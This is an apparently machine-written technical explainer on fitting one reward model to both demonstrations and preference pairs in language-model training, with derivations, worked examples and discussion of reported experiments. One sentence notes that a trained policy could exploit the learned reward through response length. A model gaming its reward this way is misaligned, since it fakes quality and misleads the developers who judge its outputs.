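# Learning one reward from demonstrations and preference pairs in language model training

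## Demonstrations, preference pairs and the three-stage pipeline

Joint reward learning is a method for training language models to give answers that people want. It fits a single scoring function to two kinds of human feedback, example answers and comparisons between answers. Developers more often use the two kinds one after the other, in a three-stage training pipeline. Researchers proposed the joint method in 2024 because the scoring function in that pipeline learns from the comparisons and hardly at all from the example answers.

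Both approaches start from a pretrained language model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large body of text. Given a prompt x, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. The distribution π over responses is the model's policy.

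### The two kinds of data

A demonstration is a prompt with a response that a person or a strong model wrote as a good answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took their demonstrations from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary of it. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. His post is the prompt, and the response is his own two-sentence summary, in which he says he is terrified about his first date after three years in a relationship and asks what to bring. After filtering for quality and length, they kept 123,169 posts with their summaries.

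A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a rater marked as better. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The rater prefers a response that suggests politely acknowledging the delay, giving a reason and naming a new deadline over one that begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time". The polite response on its own also serves as a demonstration.

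A demonstration shows which response the writer chose from everything they could have written, but not which alternatives they rejected. A preference pair includes the rejected response, but it records only a relative judgement, so both responses may be poor. According to Zeng and colleagues, demonstrations are typically more expensive to collect.

### The three stages and their losses

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of the three-stage pipeline, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for the first stage and ranked model outputs for the second. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 training prompts respectively, and the prompts for the last stage had no human labels.

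**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The developer adjusts the pretrained model to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, that is, to maximise the average over demonstrations of

log π(y|x).

Since π(y|x) is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the training step is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, now on selected text. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from an unimportant one, such as a different choice of synonym. It also trains the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the bad ones.

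**Reward modelling.** A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores response y to prompt x, and a reward model is a network that computes it. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs by taking the SFT model, removing its last layer and training the network to output a single number. Write y⁺ for the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ for the other. Training maximises the average over preference pairs of

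log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid σ turns a difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73 and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the rater chooses y⁺. To gather pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The resulting preferences are noisy. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and in cross-validation the reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy.

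**Reinforcement learning.** The developer now trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying near the SFT model. Writing π0 for the SFT model in its role as reference model, the objective is to maximise, on average over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself generates,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ).

The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from π0. Ouyang and colleagues optimised this objective with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples responses, raises the probability of those that score better than expected, and limits the size of each change. For the main InstructGPT models, they mixed in pretraining updates to stop performance from falling on public language benchmarks.

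The pipeline did well on human preference, the measure it was trained to improve. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points). They also preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The pipeline is therefore a strong baseline for any joint method.

### KL divergence and the solution of the last stage

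The penalty in the reinforcement learning stage is, on average, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a fixed prompt,

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π0 rules out entirely. The order of the arguments matters, because the average uses the probabilities of the distribution that stands first. SFT, seen this way, minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model, so the demonstrators stand first. In the reinforcement learning stage the policy stands first.

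Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single response, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text are unreliable.

If the policy could be any distribution at all, the penalised problem would have an exact solution, and everything in the joint method rests on it. Define

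πᵣ(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where the normaliser Z(x) = Σ π0(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ), summed over all responses, makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through this distribution:

r(x, y) = β log( πᵣ(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Put this expression for r into the objective. The terms in log π0 cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ πᵣ).

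The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative. So the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = πᵣ.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, π0 gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights π0 · exp(r/β) are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, Z is 2.15, and the optimal policy is about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The best response rises from 0.1 to 0.34 but stays below the middle one, which was three times as likely under π0. Lowering β to 0.5 gives the best response 66% of the probability. Raising β to 5 gives it only 13%, and the policy stays close to π0. β is also called the temperature, because a smaller value makes the policy follow the reward more sharply.

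Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies each weight and Z by the same factor. It does not change the reward-modelling loss either, because that loss depends only on differences between rewards. Preference pairs therefore cannot determine the overall level of the reward.

For a real language model, training can only approximate the formula. There are far too many possible responses to sum over, so nobody can compute Z, and a finite network may not be able to represent πᵣ exactly. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat PPO and related algorithms as ways to solve the problem approximately from samples.

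### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a high reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is near-optimal for it. For example, an observer who sees a commuter take the longer road every morning can infer that the commuter dislikes traffic more than distance. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the commuter is indifferent between all roads, any choice is optimal and the observer learns nothing from it. The softmax formula above reduces this ambiguity, because under it an indifferent person would reproduce π0. If a person writes polite answers more often than π0 does, that is evidence that politeness earns reward. Applying this idea to demonstrations gives their likelihood in terms of r.

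SFT, by contrast, copies the behaviour without inferring the writer's goal. Zeng and colleagues expect the inverse approach to generalise better because errors accumulate when a model copies. One odd token makes the text unlike any demonstration, so the next token is more likely to be wrong too. Their tutorial also reports a newer result that weakens this argument. A policy that minimises the SFT loss exactly has guarantees that do not deteriorate on long tasks. Neural network training does not minimise the loss exactly, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how much this matters. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the inverse approach has an advantage for language models.

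The assumption of near-optimal behaviour also needs checking against the data. In the summarisation study, raters preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback over the Reddit posters' own summaries about 65% of the time, after correcting for length. The posters were competent, but a reward that ranked their summaries highest would have contradicted the raters' preferences. A larger temperature β helps somewhat, because it allows for writers who often miss the best answer.

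### The complaint against the stages

In the staged pipeline, SFT uses only the demonstrations and the reward model is trained only on the preference pairs. In *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that this leaves much of the data under-used and creates a mismatch between the reward model and the text that the policy comes to generate. In the later conference version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025), they say more carefully that a reward estimated from preference data alone is "likely not as accurate" as one estimated from both sources.

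In its short form, that the reward model never learns from the demonstrations, the complaint is slightly too strong. The demonstrations reach the reward model by side routes:

- In InstructGPT the reward model started from the SFT model's weights, which the demonstrations had already shaped. (In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Ouyang and colleagues write only that they fine-tuned GPT-3 for the purpose, which may be a shortened description.)
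- Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all rewards so that the demonstrations scored zero on average. A uniform shift cancels in Z, so this step tells the optimal policy nothing about which responses are good.
- Stiennon and colleagues included the Reddit posters' summaries among the responses that raters compared. There the demonstrations did enter the reward model's loss, as members of preference pairs.

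The demonstrations also influence the final policy through π0, which anchors the reinforcement learning stage. But the reward model's loss still has no term that treats the act of writing a demonstration as evidence about the reward.

The value of the missing term depends on whether the two datasets reflect the same reward. This is fairly plausible for InstructGPT, since one team of contractors both wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. It is less plausible for the Reddit summaries, where the posters wrote for other readers of the site and hired raters judged the summaries according to a researcher's instructions. If the two datasets reflect different standards for a good answer, a single reward fitted to both will be a compromise between them.

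### The joint proposal

In a preprint posted in June 2024, Li and colleagues describe Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which trains one reward on both datasets and trains the policy alongside it in a single stage. The paper appeared under a second title, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024), at a NeurIPS workshop later that year, and under a third at ICLR in 2025. A related workshop paper, *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), applied inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations alone. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues is dated October 2026 and has been accepted by *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*. Five of the seven AIHF authors are among its nine authors, so its favourable account of AIHF is not independent.

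According to the ICLR abstract, the method improves on existing ones "by large margins", especially when one dataset is much larger than the other. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what probability a reward assigns to a demonstration and what probability it assigns to a rater's choice between two responses. The reader also needs to know whether a model trained on the sum of the two log-likelihoods gives better answers than one trained in the three stages.

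## Deriving the likelihood of a demonstration

The KL-regularised model treats a demonstration as a draw from the softmax policy πᵣ, so the probability that a reward r assigns to a demonstration y is πᵣ(y|x). Taking logarithms of the closed form gives

log πᵣ(y|x) = log π0(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

The demonstration term is the average of this quantity over all demonstrations. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the whole objective, with β set to 1, and Li and colleagues use it as half of theirs.

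The reference model is fixed, so log π0(y|x) is a constant and has no effect on the fit. The term r(x, y)/β grows when the reward model raises its score for the demonstrated response. The normaliser Z(x) grows when the score of any response goes up, most of all for responses that π0 makes likely, and a larger Z(x) lowers the likelihood. Without log Z(x), the reward model could improve the fit indefinitely by raising every score.

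### The gradient

Let θ stand for the parameters of the reward model and ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. The first part contributes nothing, and the second contributes ∇r(x, y)/β. The third needs the chain rule. Since Z(x) is a sum over all responses y′,

∇ log Z(x) = ∇Z(x) / Z(x) = (1/Z(x)) Σ π0(y′|x) · exp( r(x, y′)/β ) · ∇r(x, y′)/β.

Dividing each factor π0(y′|x) · exp( r(x, y′)/β ) by Z(x) gives exactly πᵣ(y′|x), so the sum is an average over the policy:

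∇ log Z(x) = (1/β) Σ πᵣ(y′|x) · ∇r(x, y′).

Subtracting this from the second part gives the rule for learning from a demonstration:

∇ log πᵣ(y|x) = (1/β) · [ ∇r(x, y) − Σ πᵣ(y′|x) · ∇r(x, y′) ].

The gradient of a demonstration's log-likelihood is the reward gradient on the demonstration minus its average over the policy's own samples. A training step therefore raises the reward of what the person wrote and lowers the reward of what the current policy would write. The two effects cancel once the policy writes like the demonstrators. We can't compute the normaliser for a language model, but we can estimate the average that replaces it in the gradient from sampled responses. This sampling adds computation compared with SFT, which needs no samples from the policy.

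Li and colleagues derive the same rule token by token. They give each token its own reward and define the value V of a partial response as β times the logarithm of a normaliser over the next token. The log-probability of a token is then log π0 plus (Q − V)/β, where Q is the token's reward plus the value of the text that results. Summing over a response adds the token rewards into the total reward and cancels every value except that of the bare prompt, which corresponds to β log Z(x). Their version also has a discount factor that gives later tokens less weight, but without discounting it becomes the formula above.

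### An example with three responses

The earlier example has one prompt and three possible responses, here called A, B and C, with π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), r = (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. The policy is (0.279, 0.379, 0.343), to three decimals. If the reward model is a table with one adjustable number per response, the gradient of C's reward is (0, 0, 1).

Now a person writes C. The gradient is (0, 0, 1) minus the policy, or (−0.279, −0.379, +0.657). A gradient step of size 0.5 changes the rewards to (−0.14, 0.81, 2.33) and the policy to (0.235, 0.304, 0.462). C's log-likelihood rises from −1.07 to −0.77. B loses more reward than A because the policy gave B a higher probability. The gradient's components add up to zero, which is consistent with the policy staying the same when all rewards for a prompt shift by the same amount.

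The factor 1/β disappears in this example because β is 1. Li and colleagues include it in front of the difference at the end of their appendix proof, as in the derivation here, but omit it from the lemma in the main text and from the update rule in their algorithm. At β = 0.5, with the same rewards, the exact gradient for a demonstration of C is (−0.145, −0.536, +0.681), and the lemma gives half of that. In training on demonstrations alone, the missing factor only rescales the step size. Joint training multiplies this gradient by the demonstration weight w1 and adds the preference gradient, so the printed rule with weight w1 maximises the stated objective with weight β·w1. At β = 0.1, a nominal weight of 1 therefore acts as 0.1. The method still works because w1 can be adjusted to compensate, but a value of w1 chosen for one implementation may not suit another that uses a different rule.

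### What demonstrations identify

Suppose that many people answer the same prompt, and write π_E(y|x) for the share of them who give response y. Averaged over these demonstrations, the gradient for a table of rewards is (π_E − πᵣ)/β. It is zero when the policy matches the demonstrators, and putting πᵣ = π_E into the formula that expresses the reward through its policy gives

r(x, y)/β = log( π_E(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) + c(x),

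where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. So demonstrations determine how much more, or less, often people write a response than the reference model does. They do not determine the constant, which means that a score of 3 on one prompt and a score of 1 on another cannot be compared. They do not determine β either: doubling every reward and the temperature together gives the same policy.

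The choice of π0 can change the ranking of responses. Suppose the demonstrators write A, B and C with shares 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the log-ratios are −0.41, 0 and 1.10. C ranks first and A last, even though the demonstrators write A most often, because the reference model writes A more often still. With the same demonstrations and a uniform π0, the log-ratios are 0.18, −0.11 and −0.11, and A ranks first.

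Li and colleagues prove that the reward is unique, but only for the uniform case. In their appendix, they fix the reward of one response and show that the frequencies in the data then determine the rewards of all the others. But their algorithm penalises departures from an initial policy, so the reward it learns is relative to that policy and the proof does not directly apply to it.

The reference model is usually the SFT model. If SFT had copied the demonstrators perfectly, π0 would equal π_E, the log-ratio would be zero everywhere, and the demonstration term would teach the reward model nothing. In practice the copy is imperfect, so the reward model learns whatever SFT missed. That probably includes some skill, but it will also include habits. For example, if demonstrators make a certain typing error once in a thousand responses and the reference model makes it once in ten thousand, the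 log-ratio for responses that contain the error is about 2.3. The formula rewards whatever demonstrators do more often than the reference model, even when it is undesirable.

The frequency argument also needs every response to occur at least once, since a response that never occurs has a log-frequency of minus infinity. Most demonstration datasets hold a single response per prompt. In the example, if C is the only demonstration, the gradient with respect to C's reward is 1 minus the policy's probability of C. This is always positive, so training a table of rewards would raise C's reward without limit. A neural network avoids this only because prompts share parameters and training stops, so its final reward depends on how parameters are shared and when training stops, as well as on the data.

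The second is the assumption that the writer knows every possible response, which the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues lists as a limitation of the model. A student who writes a polite email has not compared it with every other possible email. Under the likelihood, the polite email is still evidence against all of them, including better ones the student never thought of.

### How the demonstration term differs from supervised fine-tuning

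SFT also maximises the average of log π(y|x) over demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues explain in their tutorial that inverse reinforcement learning has the same objective, with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward.

The constraint alone rules out very little. If π and π0 both give some probability to every response, then π is the optimal policy for the reward β log(π/π0). So if the reward model can represent every function, all such policies are available, and the best one, as in SFT, reproduces the demonstrators' frequencies. The inverse approach can give a different answer only if something limits the reward or the training.

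The difference from SFT is easiest to see with a small reward class. Suppose the reward in the three-response example must be a single weight w times a politeness score of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and the demonstrators' shares are still 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their average politeness is 0.9. The gradient is zero when the policy has the same average, at w = 0.73. The resulting policy is (0.362, 0.377, 0.262), whereas SFT with a flexible enough model would return (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The restricted fit matches the demonstrators on politeness and otherwise stays as close to π0 as it can. With a uniform reference, this is the older maximum-entropy method of inverse reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues cite a proof that, for rewards linear in their features, the two are dual forms of one problem.

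A restriction like this helps when the features capture what people care about and the rest of the demonstrators' behaviour is noise, but it hurts when the features leave out something important. A reward network with billions of parameters is much less restricted. Any remaining limits come from its architecture and training, so their effect is hard to predict from the mathematics.

The training procedure may be another source of difference. SFT trains the policy only on text that people wrote. The inverse approach also trains it on its own responses, scored by the reward model, and can do so on prompts that have no demonstration. Whether this helps depends on how well the reward model scores unfamiliar responses.

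### Does the inverse approach generalise better?

The argument for the inverse approach is that errors accumulate when a model copies demonstrations, and Zeng, Liu and colleagues give the same motivation for their method. An older theoretical result shows that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of 0.1% per step and one point at stake in each step, a model could lose roughly 10 points on a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

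That is a worst case, and a 2024 paper by Foster, Block and Misra gives a newer result in favour of exact SFT on long tasks. According to the tutorial, performance in their experiments did not get worse with length either. Pinsker's inequality helps explain how this can be true. The SFT loss measures, up to a constant, the KL divergence between the demonstrators' and the model's distributions over whole responses, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs between the two by at most √(KL/2). If a response earns a total score between 0 and 1, the model's average score therefore falls short of the demonstrators' by at most √(KL/2), whatever the number of tokens. For example, a divergence of 0.02 limits the shortfall to 0.1. Length still matters indirectly, because the divergence adds up over tokens and so can be larger for longer responses.

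The tutorial also cites a paper on changed transition dynamics as support for the claim that inverse methods are more robust. That setting has little bearing on text generation, where the transition never changes because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. The tutorial describes the language setting as deterministic, tree-shaped, and simpler than the settings imitation theory usually assumes.

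So the theory does not establish a general advantage for the inverse approach. With an unrestricted reward and exact training, that approach ends at the same policy as SFT and has the same guarantees. The tutorial's reservation about inexact training applies to both approaches, and the inverse approach has two networks to train inexactly instead of one. According to the tutorial, Wulfmeier and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to fixed SFT datasets in 2024, and their method kept the responses diverse while maximising task performance. That is a specific benefit, and it provides little evidence about long responses.

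### Results for a reward learned from demonstrations alone

Zeng, Liu and colleagues supply a guarantee as well as experiments. They replace the unknown population of demonstrators by a finite dataset of |D| demonstrations and bound the error that this introduces into the log-likelihood. If rewards lie between 0 and C_r, and log π0 never falls below a negative number C_p, then with probability above 1 − δ the error is at most

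(C_r − C_p) · √( ln(2/δ) / (2|D|) ).

For instance, with 200,000 demonstrations, rewards up to 10, a floor of −200 on log π0 (about 200 tokens at an average log-probability of −1) and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.64, which is small next to a log-likelihood that can be as low as −200. However, a bound of this form covers only one reward chosen in advance. Training picks the reward that fits the data best, and covering that choice would normally require another term for the size of the reward class. The bound also doesn't compare the method with SFT, whose loss on a finite dataset has the same kind of error.

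In the experiments, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summarisation data and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models. They compared their method with SFT and with SPIN, which pairs each demonstration with the model's own response, treats the demonstration as the winner and trains the policy on these pairs without a separate reward model. They report higher win rates than both, as judged by ChatGPT, and better results on public benchmarks.

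The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues reports results for this method with the Mistral model on UltraChat. Both the policy and the reward started from a checkpoint that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, so the reward could learn only what SFT had not already captured. The checkpoint averaged 5.37 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions scored out of ten. One round of the inverse method raised the average to 6.33, and a second round raised it to 6.60. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after two.

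The gain of 1.23 points over SFT alone is large and supports the claim that demonstrations contain something SFT does not extract. The evidence for an advantage over SPIN is weaker. After one round the two methods differed by 0.17 on average, SPIN was slightly ahead on the first turn (6.75 against 6.71), and the tutorial's table has no error bars. The wide gap after two rounds comes mostly from SPIN's collapse, which the tutorial does not explain. The experiment also tested a close variant of the demonstration term, because the authors trained the reward with a sigmoid loss on pairs of a demonstration and a model response instead of using the exact gradient.

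On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the learned reward beat two rewards implied by policies, the log-probability under the SFT model and the log-ratio of the SPIN policy to its reference. The log-ratio has the same form as the reward that demonstrations identify, so the comparison suggests some benefit from training a separate network to compute the reward, at least with these models.

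*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), a more recent method that deliberately restricts the reward to a function of eight numbers describing each response. These include a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the shares of several topics, and the response's length. A logistic classifier D is trained to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own responses using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 inputs in all. The reward is log D, where D is the estimated probability that a response is a demonstration.

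This objective differs from the demonstration term, but the two are related. If p_E and p_π are the densities of demonstrations and policy samples over the eight features, the best possible classifier is p_E/(p_E + p_π). Its logarithm rises with the ratio p_E/p_π, the same kind of ratio that determines the maximum-likelihood reward, with the current policy in place of π0. A response with a ratio of 10 gets a reward of −0.095 and one with a ratio of 100 gets −0.010, whereas the log-ratios are 2.3 and 4.6. PARED's reward therefore flattens out for responses that already look like demonstrations. The classifier goes out of date as the policy changes, so PARED refits it on recent responses throughout training.

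Wiliński and colleagues took prompts from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and had GPT-5.1 write demonstrations for them, half for adult and half for child users. They first used the reward to choose among 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, without training that model. The classifier separated demonstrations from the model's responses well. Given one of each, it would rank the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Yet the response with the highest reward beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of decided comparisons, and for adults the interval (48.8 to 59.3%) included an even split. They suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to matter much. The reward may also rely on features that distinguish GPT-5.1's writing from GPT-OSS-20B's, which need not help it identify the better of two GPT-OSS-20B responses.

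In the main experiment they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already tuned by its developer to follow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results on 400 unseen prompts per audience, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original Instruct model, excluding ties, with 95% intervals in brackets. In the rows marked "direct scores", the reward was the average of the Gemma model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no classifier. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the policy on pairs in which the demonstration was the winner and a saved policy response the loser.

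| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% (75.7–81.9) | 57.9% (54.0–61.7) |
| DPO | 46.9% (42.4–51.5) | – |
| Direct scores | 72.4% (68.5–75.9) | – |
| PARED | 72.1% (68.4–75.5) | 64.6% (60.6–68.3) |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% (78.9–84.7) | – |
| SFT, then direct scores | 73.8% (70.4–77.0) | – |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% (83.0–88.2) | 65.5% (61.6–69.1) |

With 4,000 demonstrations, plain imitation beat the inverse method when both started from the Instruct model. PARED also did no better than the direct scores from that starting point, so its gain over the original model may come more from the Gemma evaluator than from the demonstrations. The evidence for learning a reward from demonstrations comes from the runs that began with SFT. Optimising the direct scores after SFT made the model worse than SFT alone, while PARED improved it by almost seven points,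 with gains for both adults (71.9 to 80.1%) and children (85.8 to 91.5%). The classifier had learned which values of the two scores and the other features were typical of the demonstrations, and aiming for those worked better than maximising the scores.

With 500 demonstrations, PARED scored 64.6% and SFT scored 57.9% from the same starting point, though the intervals overlap slightly. Running SFT first raised the pooled figure by less than a point and shifted the gains from adults to children. These results give some support to the view that a restricted reward makes better use of scarce demonstrations. The judge compared each model only with the Instruct model, so differences between rows are indirect. PARED's lead over DPO after SFT is also uncertain because their intervals overlap.

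The gain partly carried over to a second model, Gemma 3-4B. With the same demonstrations, SFT alone was level with the Instruct model at 50.1%, and SFT followed by PARED reached 61.8%, with most of the improvement on the children's prompts. Even with named features, the reward could still be exploited through response length, though this shortcut was visible because length was one of the eight.

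## Deriving the likelihood of a preference pair

A rater chooses between two responses, whereas the demonstration term describes a choice among all possible responses. To use one reward for both, Li and colleagues restrict the softmax policy πᵣ to the two responses in the pair. They keep the ratio between the two probabilities and rescale them to add up to one:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = πᵣ(y⁺|x) / ( πᵣ(y⁺|x) + πᵣ(y⁻|x) ).

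Both probabilities contain the factor 1/Z(x), so the normaliser cancels. Inserting the softmax formula and rearranging gives

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )/β + log( π0(y⁺|x) / π0(y⁻|x) ) ).

The preference term is the average logarithm of this probability over all pairs. It takes much less computation than the demonstration term, because it needs only the scores of two known responses and no samples from the policy.

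The reference probabilities cancel in a comparison only if π0 gives both responses the same probability, so they cancel in every comparison only if π0 is uniform. In that case the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with the reward difference divided by β.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Moving from a choice among all responses to a choice between two relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The softmax policy has this property because the ratio πᵣ(y)/πᵣ(y′) depends only on the rewards and reference probabilities of y and y′. The claim that people's choices also have it is an empirical assumption.

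The property fails when some options are near-duplicates. Suppose a prompt asks for a thank-you note, and people are evenly divided between a brief note and a warm one. The warm note exists in two wordings that differ by a single synonym, so half of the demonstrators write the brief note and a quarter write each warm wording. The property then implies that a rater comparing the brief note with the first warm wording will choose the brief one two times out of three. But the raters like both kinds of note equally, so they will split evenly. The second wording took probability away from the first without affecting the brief note. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after a version in which a city repaints half of its buses.

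Such near-duplicates are common in language because the same answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one exact response depends on how many paraphrases it has as well as on its quality. A rater comparing two finished texts has no reason to count paraphrases.

### The reference factor

Li and colleagues derive the general formula, then adopt the Bradley–Terry version, which assumes a uniform reference, and use it in their training algorithm. Their demonstration term and policy objective, however, keep the initial policy π0, which is far from uniform. The demonstration and preference terms in the final objective therefore assume different references, although Li and colleagues present the derivation as a way to ensure "internal model consistency". Zeng and colleagues repeat the derivation and combine the two terms in the same way.

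The three-response example from the demonstration term, with π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, shows how large the difference can be.

| Comparison | Bradley–Terry | Reference factor kept |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 0.731 | 0.576 |
| C beats B | 0.731 | 0.475 |
| C beats A | 0.881 | 0.552 |

C's reward is one point higher than B's, which multiplies the odds of choosing C over B by 2.72. B is three times as likely as C under π0, which divides those odds by 3. If the reference factor is kept, the rater therefore chooses B slightly more often, despite its lower reward.

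The factor can be far larger for real responses, because log π0 is a sum over tokens. If one response is ten tokens longer than another and tokens have an average log-probability of −1, the longer response starts with odds of about 1 to 22,000. At β = 1, its reward would have to be ten points higher to make the odds even. Li and colleagues assume, for ease of exposition, that both responses have the same length, which hides this effect.

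Fitting the wrong version changes the final policy as well as the reward. Suppose first that raters behave as in the right-hand column and the developer fits the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model then learns r + β log π0 instead of r. Reinforcement learning multiplies by π0 a second time, so the policy becomes proportional to π0² · exp(r/β). In the example, this policy is (0.531, 0.361, 0.109) instead of the intended (0.279, 0.379, 0.343), so the best response gets about a ninth of the probability instead of about a third.

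Now suppose raters follow Bradley–Terry and the developer keeps the reference factor in the loss. The learned reward is r − β log π0, which cancels the reference in reinforcement learning. The policy is then (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), the same as with no reference model. This second error is probably the more dangerous for a language model, because the reference keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably.

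### Which version describes a rater

Discrete choice theory is the study of how people choose from a fixed set of options. Zeng and colleagues describe two explanations from the theory for why choices vary from one occasion to the next.

In the random utility model, the rater perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), their difference has a logistic distribution, so the probability of choosing y⁺ is exactly the sigmoid of the reward difference. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which contains no reference term.

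In the perturbed utility model, the chooser maximises expected reward minus a penalty, which may represent a limited capacity to process information or an aversion to ambiguity. If the penalty is the KL divergence from a default policy, the result is the softmax formula, including the reference. The likelihood of a preference pair therefore depends on the rater's default. A demonstrator has to produce a text, and the texts that come to mind easily are a plausible default. A rater only has to pick the left or the right response, so a sensible default before reading them is an even split. With that default, the model also gives Bradley–Terry.

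The thank-you notes support the same conclusion. Suppose π0 writes the three texts as often as the demonstrators do (a half, a quarter and a quarter). The demonstration term then assigns all three the same reward, and Bradley–Terry correctly predicts that raters split evenly between the brief note and a warm one. Keeping the reference factor in the pair instead predicts two to one for the brief note. Using a uniform reference in both terms gives the same wrong prediction, since the demonstration term then assigns the brief note a higher reward because it is more common.

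The inconsistent combination is therefore probably the better description of people, but the derivation from one choice rule does not justify it. The two terms share a reward, and each has its own account of how that reward leads to a choice. On this reading, the preference term does not rely on independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it comes from a separate assumption about raters.

Preference data alone cannot show which version is right, because any set of choices that fits one version with reward r fits the other equally well with r shifted by β log π0. Demonstrations can distinguish the two if demonstrators and raters share a reward. In the earlier example, demonstrators write A, B and C with shares 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while π0 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which implies that C has the highest reward and A the lowest. With equal temperatures, Bradley–Terry raters would choose C over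 B 75% of the time and B over A 60% of the time. Raters who follow the reference version would split evenly between B and C and choose A over B 57% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, a different rater temperature could only move these figures towards or away from 50%, so a majority for A over B would count against Bradley–Terry at any temperature. A majority for B over A would be inconclusive by itself, because the reference version also predicts one if the raters' temperature is below about 0.58 times the demonstrators'. The two comparisons together would settle the question, because the log-odds of C over B are always 2.7 times those of B over A under Bradley–Terry and never are under the reference version. Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

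### What one comparison changes

Differentiating the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, with P standing for the predicted chance that y⁺ wins, gives

∇ log P = (1/β) · (1 − P) · [ ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) ].

This is the gradient of the demonstration term for a choice between two responses. It equals the reward gradient on the chosen response minus the average reward gradient over both responses, weighted by the model's predicted probability that the rater would choose each. A training step raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, by an amount that shrinks as the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice approaches 1.

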